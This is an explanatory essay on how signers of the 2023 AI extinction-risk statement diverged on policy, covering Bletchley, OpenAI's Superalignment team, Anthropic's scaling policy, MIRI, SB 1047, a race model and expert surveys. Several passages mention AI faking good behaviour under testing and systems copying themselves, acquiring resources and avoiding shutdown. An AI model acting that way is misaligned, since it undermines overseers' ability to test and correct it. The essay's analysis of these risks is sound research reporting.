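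Sætra and Danaher defended a similar position. Risk managers often place risks on a grid by likelihood and impact. Runaway AI might be rated as low likelihood and very high impact, while discrimination by AI systems would be almost certain but have a smaller impact. A competent manager deals with both. A chemical company, for example, has to prevent spills this year while preparing for a future in which its business model may fail.

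A "yes/and" approach to present harms and extinction risk requires trade-offs when resources are fixed. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, pointed out that research money and attention are limited. Whether a warning about extinction reduces the attention given to present harms depends on how much new attention it creates. Suppose legislators spend 100 hours a year on AI, 95 of them on present harms. After the warning, they spend 300 hours, with 40 percent on extinction. They then spend 180 hours on present harms, almost twice as many as before, although the share has dropped from 95 to 60 percent. Had the total stayed at 100 hours, they would have spent only 60 on present harms.

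In June 2023 neither Hendrycks nor these critics had such a count, so they were mostly guessing. In July, Lajoie and Sridhar of Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, argued in Noema magazine that focusing on extinction could distract from surveillance, disinformation and military uses of AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) still recommended dealing with more urgent harms first, partly because researchers had limited resources.

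### Agreement in words, belief and intention

The signers all agreed to the same sentence. There is good evidence that some of them, such as Hinton, Bengio, Christiano and Yudkowsky, also believed it, because they had explained their fears at length elsewhere, so attentive readers learned little from their signatures. Readers could learn the most from the signature of someone who had never spoken publicly about extinction, but it was also hardest to know what such a signer meant. Schneier's explanation shows how badly a reader could misread a signature.

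The signers agreed even less about what they intended to do. Sætra and Danaher list four standard responses to a risk: tolerate it, treat it, transfer it, or terminate the activity that causes it. They point out that a company could acknowledge CAIS's warning and still tolerate the risk for now. Tolerating the risk fits badly with calling it a global priority, but the other three responses are all compatible with the statement. Leike was trying to treat the risk through alignment research. Altman also wanted to treat it, while asking governments to take over part of the responsibility. Yudkowsky wanted to terminate the largest training runs.

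By October, Schneier on Security had published *AI Risks* (2023), a much less hopeful account of public declarations about AI. It described "battles among deeply divided factions" beneath almost all of them, with some people worried about the far future, others about chatbots and deepfakes, and others interested mainly in revenue. The optimists and pessimists who had signed in May shared a belief about the stakes, at least where they had said so in their own words, but they had not promised each other to act on it.

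## June 2023 to 2024: the signers choose different policies

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI and Google lobbied against a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm co-sponsored it. Little more than a year earlier, Altman and Hassabis had signed the same statement as Hinton and Bengio. Governments had since begun to consider how to respond to its warning, and the signers recommended very different policies.

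### How governments responded

The British government responded first. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). In a joint account, Sunak and the company heads listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. A forum post, *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023), drew attention to the phrase, and one reader objected that the title made it look like a quotation from Sunak.

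After the statement appeared, Sunak shared it online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, would not say whether President Biden believed AI could lead to extinction. She said only that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of our time and that the administration took its risks seriously, according to *AI will kill us all* (2023), an anonymous blog's copy of a news report.

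Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the whole statement at the Royal Society on 26 October. He described a complete loss of control over AI as the most unlikely and extreme danger. He told people not to lose sleep over it and said some experts thought it would never happen. But he thought political leaders had a duty to act because so many of the biggest developers were giving the warning themselves. This is good evidence that the executives' signatures mattered, whatever their motives.

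Sunak's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He wanted to encourage innovation, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models, so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework".

Sunak's spending plans suggest how he ranked the danger against the benefits. He had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety, which he said was more than any other country had spent. He also promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and another £100 million to speed up the use of AI in medicine. (Safety researchers could use a supercomputer too, so the comparison is rough.)

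A week later, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They mentioned problems of control and alignment with human intent, but not extinction, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

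The declaration set no limit on what anyone could build. Governments resolved to cooperate and encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They promised to identify and understand the risks of the most advanced AI, and to act on them "as appropriate". They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which would have been hard to reconcile with a halt.

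The Center for AI Safety had won over optimists and pessimists by leaving remedies out of its statement, and the governments at Bletchley won over rivals in much the same way. They did agree on some practical steps, backing a report on the state of the science, led by Bengio, and planning to meet again. Britain had also encouraged the leading laboratories to publish their safety policies in time for the summit, as a minister told the UK Parliament. Without binding rules, these voluntary policies were the main check on what the companies did.

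### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Five weeks after the statement, two of its signers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced a new OpenAI team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The team's job was to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Leike wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI had no solution for controlling it. Existing methods relied on human supervision, but people could not reliably supervise a model much smarter than they were.

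A pessimist would agree with all of this. But Sutskever and Leike also called alignment "a tractable machine learning problem", and they aimed to solve its core technical challenges in four years. Their plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and then use huge amounts of computing power to let it do most of the work. To make sure that they could trust this first automated researcher, they would:

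1. Use AI systems to help people evaluate work that is too difficult for them to judge alone, and study how a model's training carries over to tasks nobody can supervise.
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and check that their tests catch the worst cases.

Leike thought people might only need to align the next generation of models, which he considered much easier than aligning a superintelligence, and could then use those models to help align their successors. He did not claim to know how to align a superintelligence. His approach relies on gradual progress, as Christiano's view did, so Yudkowsky's objection to rehearsing on weaker systems also applies to it.

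Sutskever and Leike would count the problem as solved only if they had evidence that convinced other researchers. If they could not become very confident that they had solved it, they hoped their findings would at least help people plan for that outcome. They thought success was likely but not guaranteed.

To show that it was serious, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. The promise covered a fixed amount, so the team's share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in 2023, doubled its capacity every year, and spread the promised 20 units evenly over four years. The team would get 5 units a year, which would be 5 percent of the total in the first year and about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

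The team seems to have received even less than this. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cited about six anonymous sources who said the team never came close to its promised share. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, so OpenAI could have waited until the fourth year to provide most of it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

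Five of the sources told Kahn that the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never went back to work at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for more computing power. But another source said the team had lacked computing power from the start.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work. They emphasized rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing more than theories about how to make future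 ones safe.

This is weak evidence about whether alignment is solvable, since OpenAI never carried out the plan it had announced. The team did publish research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. But the team's failure to get resources is a problem for optimists, because their case depends on companies doing the research.

Both of the team's leaders kept working on AI rather than advocating a halt. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue his alignment research. In June, Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build superintelligence. They had lost confidence in OpenAI but apparently still believed that somebody could solve the alignment problem.

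### Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic tried to deal with the same conflict between safety and competition by deciding in advance when it would stop. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised that if a model turned out to have certain dangerous abilities, it would not continue training the model or release it without certain safeguards.

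The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels American laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. A level 1 model, such as a chess program, posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe. Anthropic put its 2023 models at level 2. These might show early signs of danger, for example by giving instructions for a biological weapon, but the instructions were too unreliable to be much use or were available from a search engine. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act autonomously.

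A level 3 model would need much stronger protection against theft. Anthropic also committed to not releasing one if expert testers found a meaningful risk of catastrophe when they tried hard to misuse it. If the company's models improved faster than its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. It had not yet defined level 4, but promised to do so before reaching level 3.

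Developers can't test a model continuously during training, so the policy included a safety margin. Anthropic would test its models every time the effective computing power used in training quadrupled (a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms). It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the computing power at which the danger would appear.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of computing power, and the tests should give a warning from 100 units onward. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, just too early for a warning, and continues training. The model fails the next test, at 396 units, and Anthropic still has time to act before 600. If Anthropic tested only after every eightfold increase, the next test would come at 792 units, after the model had become dangerous.

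The calculation works only if dangerous abilities grow fairly predictably with computing power and the tests can detect them. An optimist may find both assumptions reasonable and expect the tests to improve with practice. A larger margin would not address Yudkowsky's worry that a capable model might fake good behaviour.

The policy still went further than the statement because Anthropic said publicly what evidence would make it stop. Outsiders could hold the company to this, although no law required it to comply. The policy also had an exception for extreme emergencies. For example, if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in consultation with governments. The promise to pause lasted until Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026.

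### MIRI's campaign for an international halt

On 29 May 2024, a day before the statement's first anniversary, the pessimists at MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy whose objective was "Shut it Down". MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to stop the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It believed nothing less would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity, and it considered persuading governments the most viable path, though not an easy one.

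This was a large change for an organisation that had spent most of its 24 years on technical research. It had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to communications and governance in 2023. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, "both at MIRI and in the larger field", had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It continued to support some alignment work, but thought a catastrophe that could cause extinction was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended the most advanced AI research.

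In its mission update, MIRI (2024) proposed that the halt on developing superintelligence last until people understood the technology far better, had good reason to trust their understanding, and could keep such systems away from malicious or careless people.

Anthropic and MIRI therefore both accepted that developers should stop under some conditions and could continue under others. They disagreed about what to do when the evidence was unclear. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to keep training larger models until a test showed danger, while MIRI wanted everyone to stop until researchers could show that it was safe to continue. In 2024 nobody could prove that a superintelligence would be dangerous or that it would be safe, so the choice of default largely determined whether development would continue.

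MIRI was also wary of the compromises politicians usually make to build a coalition for a law. Compromise often makes sense when half a measure brings half the benefit. But MIRI believed that if five countries agreed to a halt and a sixth built a superintelligence that nobody could control, the people in all six would die.

### California's SB 1047

The main test of these positions was SB 1047, a bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced in February 2024. It applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably more than any model had used at the time. It also covered some expensive modifications of such models.

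The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered comparable harm from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons made with the help of AI, and from AI systems acting with little human oversight. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these harms, publish a safety plan, protect their models against theft, and be able to shut them down. From 2026 they would also have needed a yearly independent audit. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers and required companies to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

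SB 1047 would have required companies to do many things they had already said they would do, but not to pause. It would also have let California's attorney general sue them if they failed to comply. In most cases he could have sought civil penalties only after serious harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. A first penalty could have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later ones up to 30 percent.

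| Signer or organisation | Position on SB 1047 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CAIS's advocacy arm | Co-sponsored it | Wanted enforceable precautions against catastrophic harm |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Supported it | Wanted a law "with real teeth", and thought California was a natural place to start |
| Yoshua Bengio | Supported it | Thought companies should not be the only judges of their own safety |
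| OpenAI | Opposed it | Wanted federal rules instead, and feared that companies and engineers would leave California |
| Anthropic | At first wanted changes; in August said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Had objected to penalties before any harm occurred and to a new state regulator |
| Google | Opposed it | Feared that it would make AI development in California harder |
| MIRI | Not a sponsor | Sought a worldwide halt, which the bill would not have brought about |

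Hinton and Bengio wrote a letter with Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig calling the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also asked the governor to sign it, some against their employers' wishes. Elon Musk, who had not signed the statement, supported the bill too. LeCun and Ng opposed it, as their views on the stakes would suggest.

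OpenAI's preference for federal rules may have been sincere. Altman had asked Congress for regulation in 2023, and a company might reasonably want to avoid fifty sets of state rules. But Congress had not passed such a law, and Wiener doubted that it would, so in practice OpenAI was choosing between this bill and going some time without a binding rule.

Some of Anthropic's objections led to amendments, including limits on penalties before harm had occurred and the removal of a planned new state agency. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was much better, though he was not certain it was worth passing. The limits on penalties made the bill less likely to punish harmless mistakes but also less useful against extinction, because no court could impose penalties afterward.

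The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public. He objected mainly that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and so might give people "a false sense of security" about smaller ones that could be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used for important decisions or in risky settings.

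Someone who worries mainly about superintelligence has reason to start with the largest models, because they are the most likely to reach new levels of ability first. Newsom was considering a wider range of harms, for which a model's size is a less reliable guide. He could therefore have fully agreed with the statement and still vetoed the bill.

### Why shared fear did not slow the race

A developer who believes superintelligence is dangerous may still think that stopping would increase the danger, because a less careful rival would then build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, applied this argument to countries in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China, partly so that it would have time to make its systems safe.

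Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turned this kind of reasoning into a formal model, which he first released in 2025. Two players, such as the United States and China, race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *π* is the probability that it is safe.
- *D* is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe.
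- *I* is the leader's cost of deploying.
- *S* is the share of the benefits that goes to the follower.

The leader's expected payoff is

*L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the follower's is

*F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, because a misaligned AGI harms both players no matter who deployed it. When a player compares leading with following, the two losses cancel. It is better to lead whenever

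*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*),

and *D* does not appear in this formula at all. (This holds as long as the follower gets less than half the benefits.)

Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* is 0), deployment costs 1, the chance of safety is 50 percent, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. A player then prefers leading to following if AGI is worth more than 2, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 102. If it is worth 50, the leader can expect to lose 26 and the follower 50, so both would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region". If each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, the range extends from 2 to 1,002. A more harmful catastrophe therefore makes the race more irrational for the players as a group without giving either of them a reason to drop out.

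This result depends heavily on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy. Let *q* be the probability that the rival does so, and suppose that both players get nothing if neither deploys. With *S* at 0, a player should then deploy only if

*πV* > *I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*.

The size of the catastrophe affects the threshold unless *q* is exactly 1, and even a small chance of mutual restraint can make that effect large. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival will also hold back, the threshold in the example rises from 2 to 12. With the same chance, if the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the threshold rises to 102.

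Tan defends his assumption by saying he is describing a race that has already begun. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which players choose beforehand whether to cooperate. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of being first. Katja Grace's comparison with a crowd on thin ice follows the same logic. So the two models differ mainly on whether a player can still expect its rival to stop. The model also treats each side as a single player with the same exposure to disaster, but a company's executives may see things differently from a government.

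The race gets worse if each player believes it is more careful than the other. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40 percent chance. With *D* at 100, leading is worth an extra 100 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 10, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the example this is more than the cost of deployment, so the player should deploy first even if AGI has no economic value. If *D* is 1,000, the premium rises to 100, so such a player has a stronger incentive to win when it fears a worse catastrophe.

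This helps explain how several laboratory heads could sign the statement and continue to compete. Each can sincerely believe that their own company is the safest, though they can't all be right.

The pessimists answer that leading does not help if nobody can align the system. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, summarised a reply to Aschenbrenner by MIRI's Rob Bensinger as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." In Tan's model, this means *π*, the chance of safety, is close to zero for everyone. If *π* is 0.1 percent instead of 50 percent, a player should want to lead only if AGI is worth more than 1,000, rather than more than 2. Whether to race therefore depends on how hard alignment is.

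Tan builds an optimistic assumption about this into the model. He supposes that the chance of safety after *τ* years of research is

*π* = 1 − e^(−*λτ*),

where *λ* measures how quickly research makes AI safer. Someone who sets *λ* at 0.1 expects a 39 percent chance of safety after five years, but someone who sets it at 0.001 expects only 0.5 percent. In both cases the chance approaches 100 percent if people wait long enough. Yudkowsky might accept this in principle, but he would presumably set *λ* very low.

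A weakness in the pessimist's answer is that even a tiny advantage in safety over a rival may be worth having if the catastrophe is bad enough. A player who is sure that somebody will build superintelligence should prefer a 0.2 percent chance of survival to a 0.1 percent chance. To reject the race, a pessimist has to argue either that the leader's extra care makes practically no difference or that governments can stop everyone, and MIRI argued both.

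The model also suggests that an accident might not slow the race. Tan argues that a limited disaster would make players expect a larger *D*, which does not affect the decision to lead, and might even speed up those who consider themselves safer. But people could also learn from an accident that alignment is harder than they thought, which would lower *π* and raise the value at which they want to lead. If a laboratory's best safety methods failed in public, its leaders might reasonably become less confident that they should be first.

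Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He suggests making the leader post a large sum before deployment, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Unlike a fine after a disaster, this could work even when the risk is extinction, because the leader would lose the money before anything went wrong. But to match the full cost to both players, the sum would have to be 2*D*, which he admits nobody could pay if *D* is the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller sum would still raise the threshold somewhat. SB 1047's first penalty, about $10 million for a model that had just crossed the $100 million line, would have been tiny by this standard.

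His other proposal is to share the benefits. If the follower received half, neither player would gain by going first. In the example with a 50 percent chance of safety, the players would wait as long as is best for both only if the follower's share were at least about 49.5 percent. A leading company or country would have to agree to give away almost half of its benefits, and its rival would have to trust it to do so.

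Bensinger wanted the United States to lead an international alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence. In the model, the alliance would reduce *q*, the chance that a rival deploys while others hold back. Its members would have to monitor each other's chips and laboratories to be sure that everyone was holding back. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, since each can see that it has time. But when one side gets close, the other will see that too, and may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing.

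## 2023 to 2026: what surveys and structured debates found about the disagreement

In Tan's model, whether racing makes sense depends largely on how quickly research makes AI safer. Surveys could show what experts believe about this, but researchers have mostly asked people how likely a catastrophe is, so the results are much better evidence about the stakes than about how tractable it is to make AI safer.

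### Polls that repeated the sentence

Pollsters have asked people whether they agree with the statement, using its exact wording. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 70 percent agreed. In 2024, the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 of the university's undergraduates, and only about 40 percent agreed. The wording was the same in both polls, so it can't explain the gap. Chance can't either if both samples were random, since the margins of error would be about 3 percentage points for the voters and 6 for the students. The students may have known more about AI or thought about it differently, but neither poll shows why people answered as they did.

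*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that used the same sentence at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, by then MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after the event.

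Before the talk, 93 percent of the 89 respondents agreed with the statement, and afterwards 96 percent did, a difference of about two people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73 to 85 percent. The audience also estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band.

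These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, so we can learn little about anyone else from their answers. There was no comparison group, and some participants may have felt they ought to look persuaded. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, too few to show a trend.

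The survey is more useful for showing how little a person's agreement with the statement reveals about how high they think the risk is. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed with the statement, but only 57 percent put the risk at 40 percent or higher, so at least 36 percent agreed while giving a lower estimate.

More recent American polls have asked about policy. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, published in September 2026, cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83 percent of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing it down, a position broad enough that both Altman and Yudkowsky could hold it. Respondents were more divided on whether American companies should hold back even if China did not agree to do the same, with 65 percent in favour.

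### What AI researchers think of the danger

Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the third, which was answered in October 2023 by 2,778 people who had recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal. The fourth took place in December 2024, but its results did not come out until September 2026, when *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, summarised them. In both surveys, Grace's team asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

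| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Most optimistic if AI progress is faster than now | 39% | 34% |
| Most optimistic at the current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Most optimistic if AI progress is slower | 35% | 34% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 70% | 72% |

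The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but opinion changed much less than this suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from 5 to 10 percent. Among respondents who were asked this question in 2023, 47 percent gave an answer of at least 10 percent, compared with 51 percent across three versions of the question in 2024.

Responses to the 2024 survey also varied widely, with a quarter of the researchers answering 1 percent or less and another quarter answering 25 percent or more. Hanania cites this spread in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. His conclusion is fair if we want a single number from the experts, but even the lower quartile of 1 percent is high for a disaster of this size. Someone who answered 1 percent could sign the statement for the reason Mowshowitz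 gave, that halving even a small risk would save many lives on average.

The surveys support Hendrycks's claim that more than a handful of people were concerned about extinction. The concern also predated 2023. In each survey, Grace's team also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The statement therefore probably did more to reveal researchers' concern than to create it.

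The surveys also give a rough idea of how many researchers are optimists in the sense used here. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48 percent of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Multiplying the two gives about 33 percent of all respondents. Altogether, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, so more than half of the people who took the danger seriously by this measure still expected things to go well. (The 5 percent threshold is arbitrary, and the remaining 25 percent were not necessarily pessimists like Yudkowsky.)

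The researchers were divided about how fast AI should progress. Between the two surveys, their estimates of the danger rose somewhat, but the share who preferred slower progress stayed about the same. Within that group, support for "much slower" progress rose from 5 to 9 percent. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. This may not mean that support has risen from the earlier 34 percent, because Grace's team asked which speed would make people most optimistic, and told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally.

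### How far to trust the surveys

Most of the researchers invited to take Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did not respond. One reader suspected that people unconcerned about AI risk had not bothered to open it. Grace and colleagues checked for such bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they could compare groups only by known characteristics, not by the opinions of people who never replied.

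We can estimate how much this could matter. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to respond as the others. If *x* is their true share, then their share of the responses is

2*x* / (2*x* + 1 − *x*) = 2*x* / (1 + *x*).

Setting this equal to the 51 percent in the 2024 survey gives an *x* of about 34 percent. Even with such a strong bias, about a third of AI researchers would put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more.

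The bias could also go the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like these may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The 2024 survey probably underrepresented employees of the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which Grace's team drew its sample.

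The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. In 2023, the researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, their combined forecast was 2116. The two events are almost the same, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart. If experts are this inconsistent about dates, we should not put much weight on the difference between a 5 percent and a 10 percent chance of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* went further and argued that framing the questions this way inherently promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. Grace replied to criticism of her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate the survey's robustness.

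A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with Grace's results, because people can believe there is a 10 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about something they expect to happen next year. Even in Grace's 2024 survey, 83 percent thought AI-generated misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of powerful AI systems with the wrong goals.

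The London survey suggests that very few researchers would have signed the statement if it had called mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "the top priority" instead of "a global priority".

### Whether experts disagree because they know different things

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics, to look for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk. He measured how well they knew some AI safety concepts and asked how much they agreed with nine common claims, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

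Respondents tended to fall into two groups. The first group saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, expected to be able to switch them off, and considered the catastrophic risks overstated. The second group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. Less worried respondents also tended to want AGI sooner.

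At least in this sample, views on the danger were correlated with views on policy. The correlation was weaker among the statement's signers, but Field's sample also included many sceptics, who have little reason to support slowing down.

Field also found that 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent agreed with both.

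Many of these experts knew little about the arguments for concern. Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Experts who knew less about such concepts tended to be less worried, so Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

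The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves. Of those who knew it well, 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But only about 25 people knew it well, so 15 percent is about four people. Some of the 25 were probably safety researchers, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They may have learned the concepts because they were already worried.

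Field also tested the explanation more directly in a small experiment. He randomly gave participants one of four short texts, including an argument by Stuart Russell, an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and, for comparison, a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but he could not show that any text had made a difference. He could easily have missed a modest effect, because the texts were short and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

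### A long debate between believers and sceptics

In April and May 2023, between the pause letter and the statement, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts in AI or other large-scale risks. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in the near future. The concerned group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The institute published the results in March 2024.

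The institute called this an adversarial collaboration, because people who disagreed had to work together to find out why. They spent many hours reading and discussing each other's arguments. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the most important was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

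To see how a crux works, let *q* be the chance that a person gives to the answer being yes. Their current estimate of the risk should then be

*P* = *q* × *P*(if yes) + (1 − *q*) × *P*(if no).

Two imaginary participants have the same estimates as the two groups. The concerned one thinks a yes to the question is 30 percent likely. She would raise her estimate to 34 percent after a yes and lower it to 14 percent after a no, for an average of 20 percent when weighted by the chance of each answer. The sceptic thinks a yes is only 5 percent likely. His estimate would rise to 1 percent after a yes and fall to about 0.07 percent after a no, for a weighted average of 0.12 percent.

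Neither can expect their own estimate to change on average, since that would be a reason to change it now, but each expects the other's to change. The sceptic gives a yes a 5 percent chance, so on average he expects her estimate to fall to 0.05 × 34 + 0.95 × 14 = 15 percent. She expects his to rise to about 0.35 percent. An event is therefore a useful crux when the two sides disagree about how likely it is but mostly agree on what it would mean.

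A yes would widen the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to 33. But the sceptic's estimate would be more than eight times as high, and the ratio between the two estimates would shrink from about 170 to 34. So how close the two sides have come depends partly on whether we measure in percentage points or in ratios.

The participants found no question whose answer was likely to settle much of their disagreement. The institute expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap between the groups, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about 1 point by 2030. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the debate. Vox argued, in a passage reproduced on the blog Ethical Psychology, that if the disagreement had come from a lack of information, so much exposure to new information and opposing views would have moved people more.

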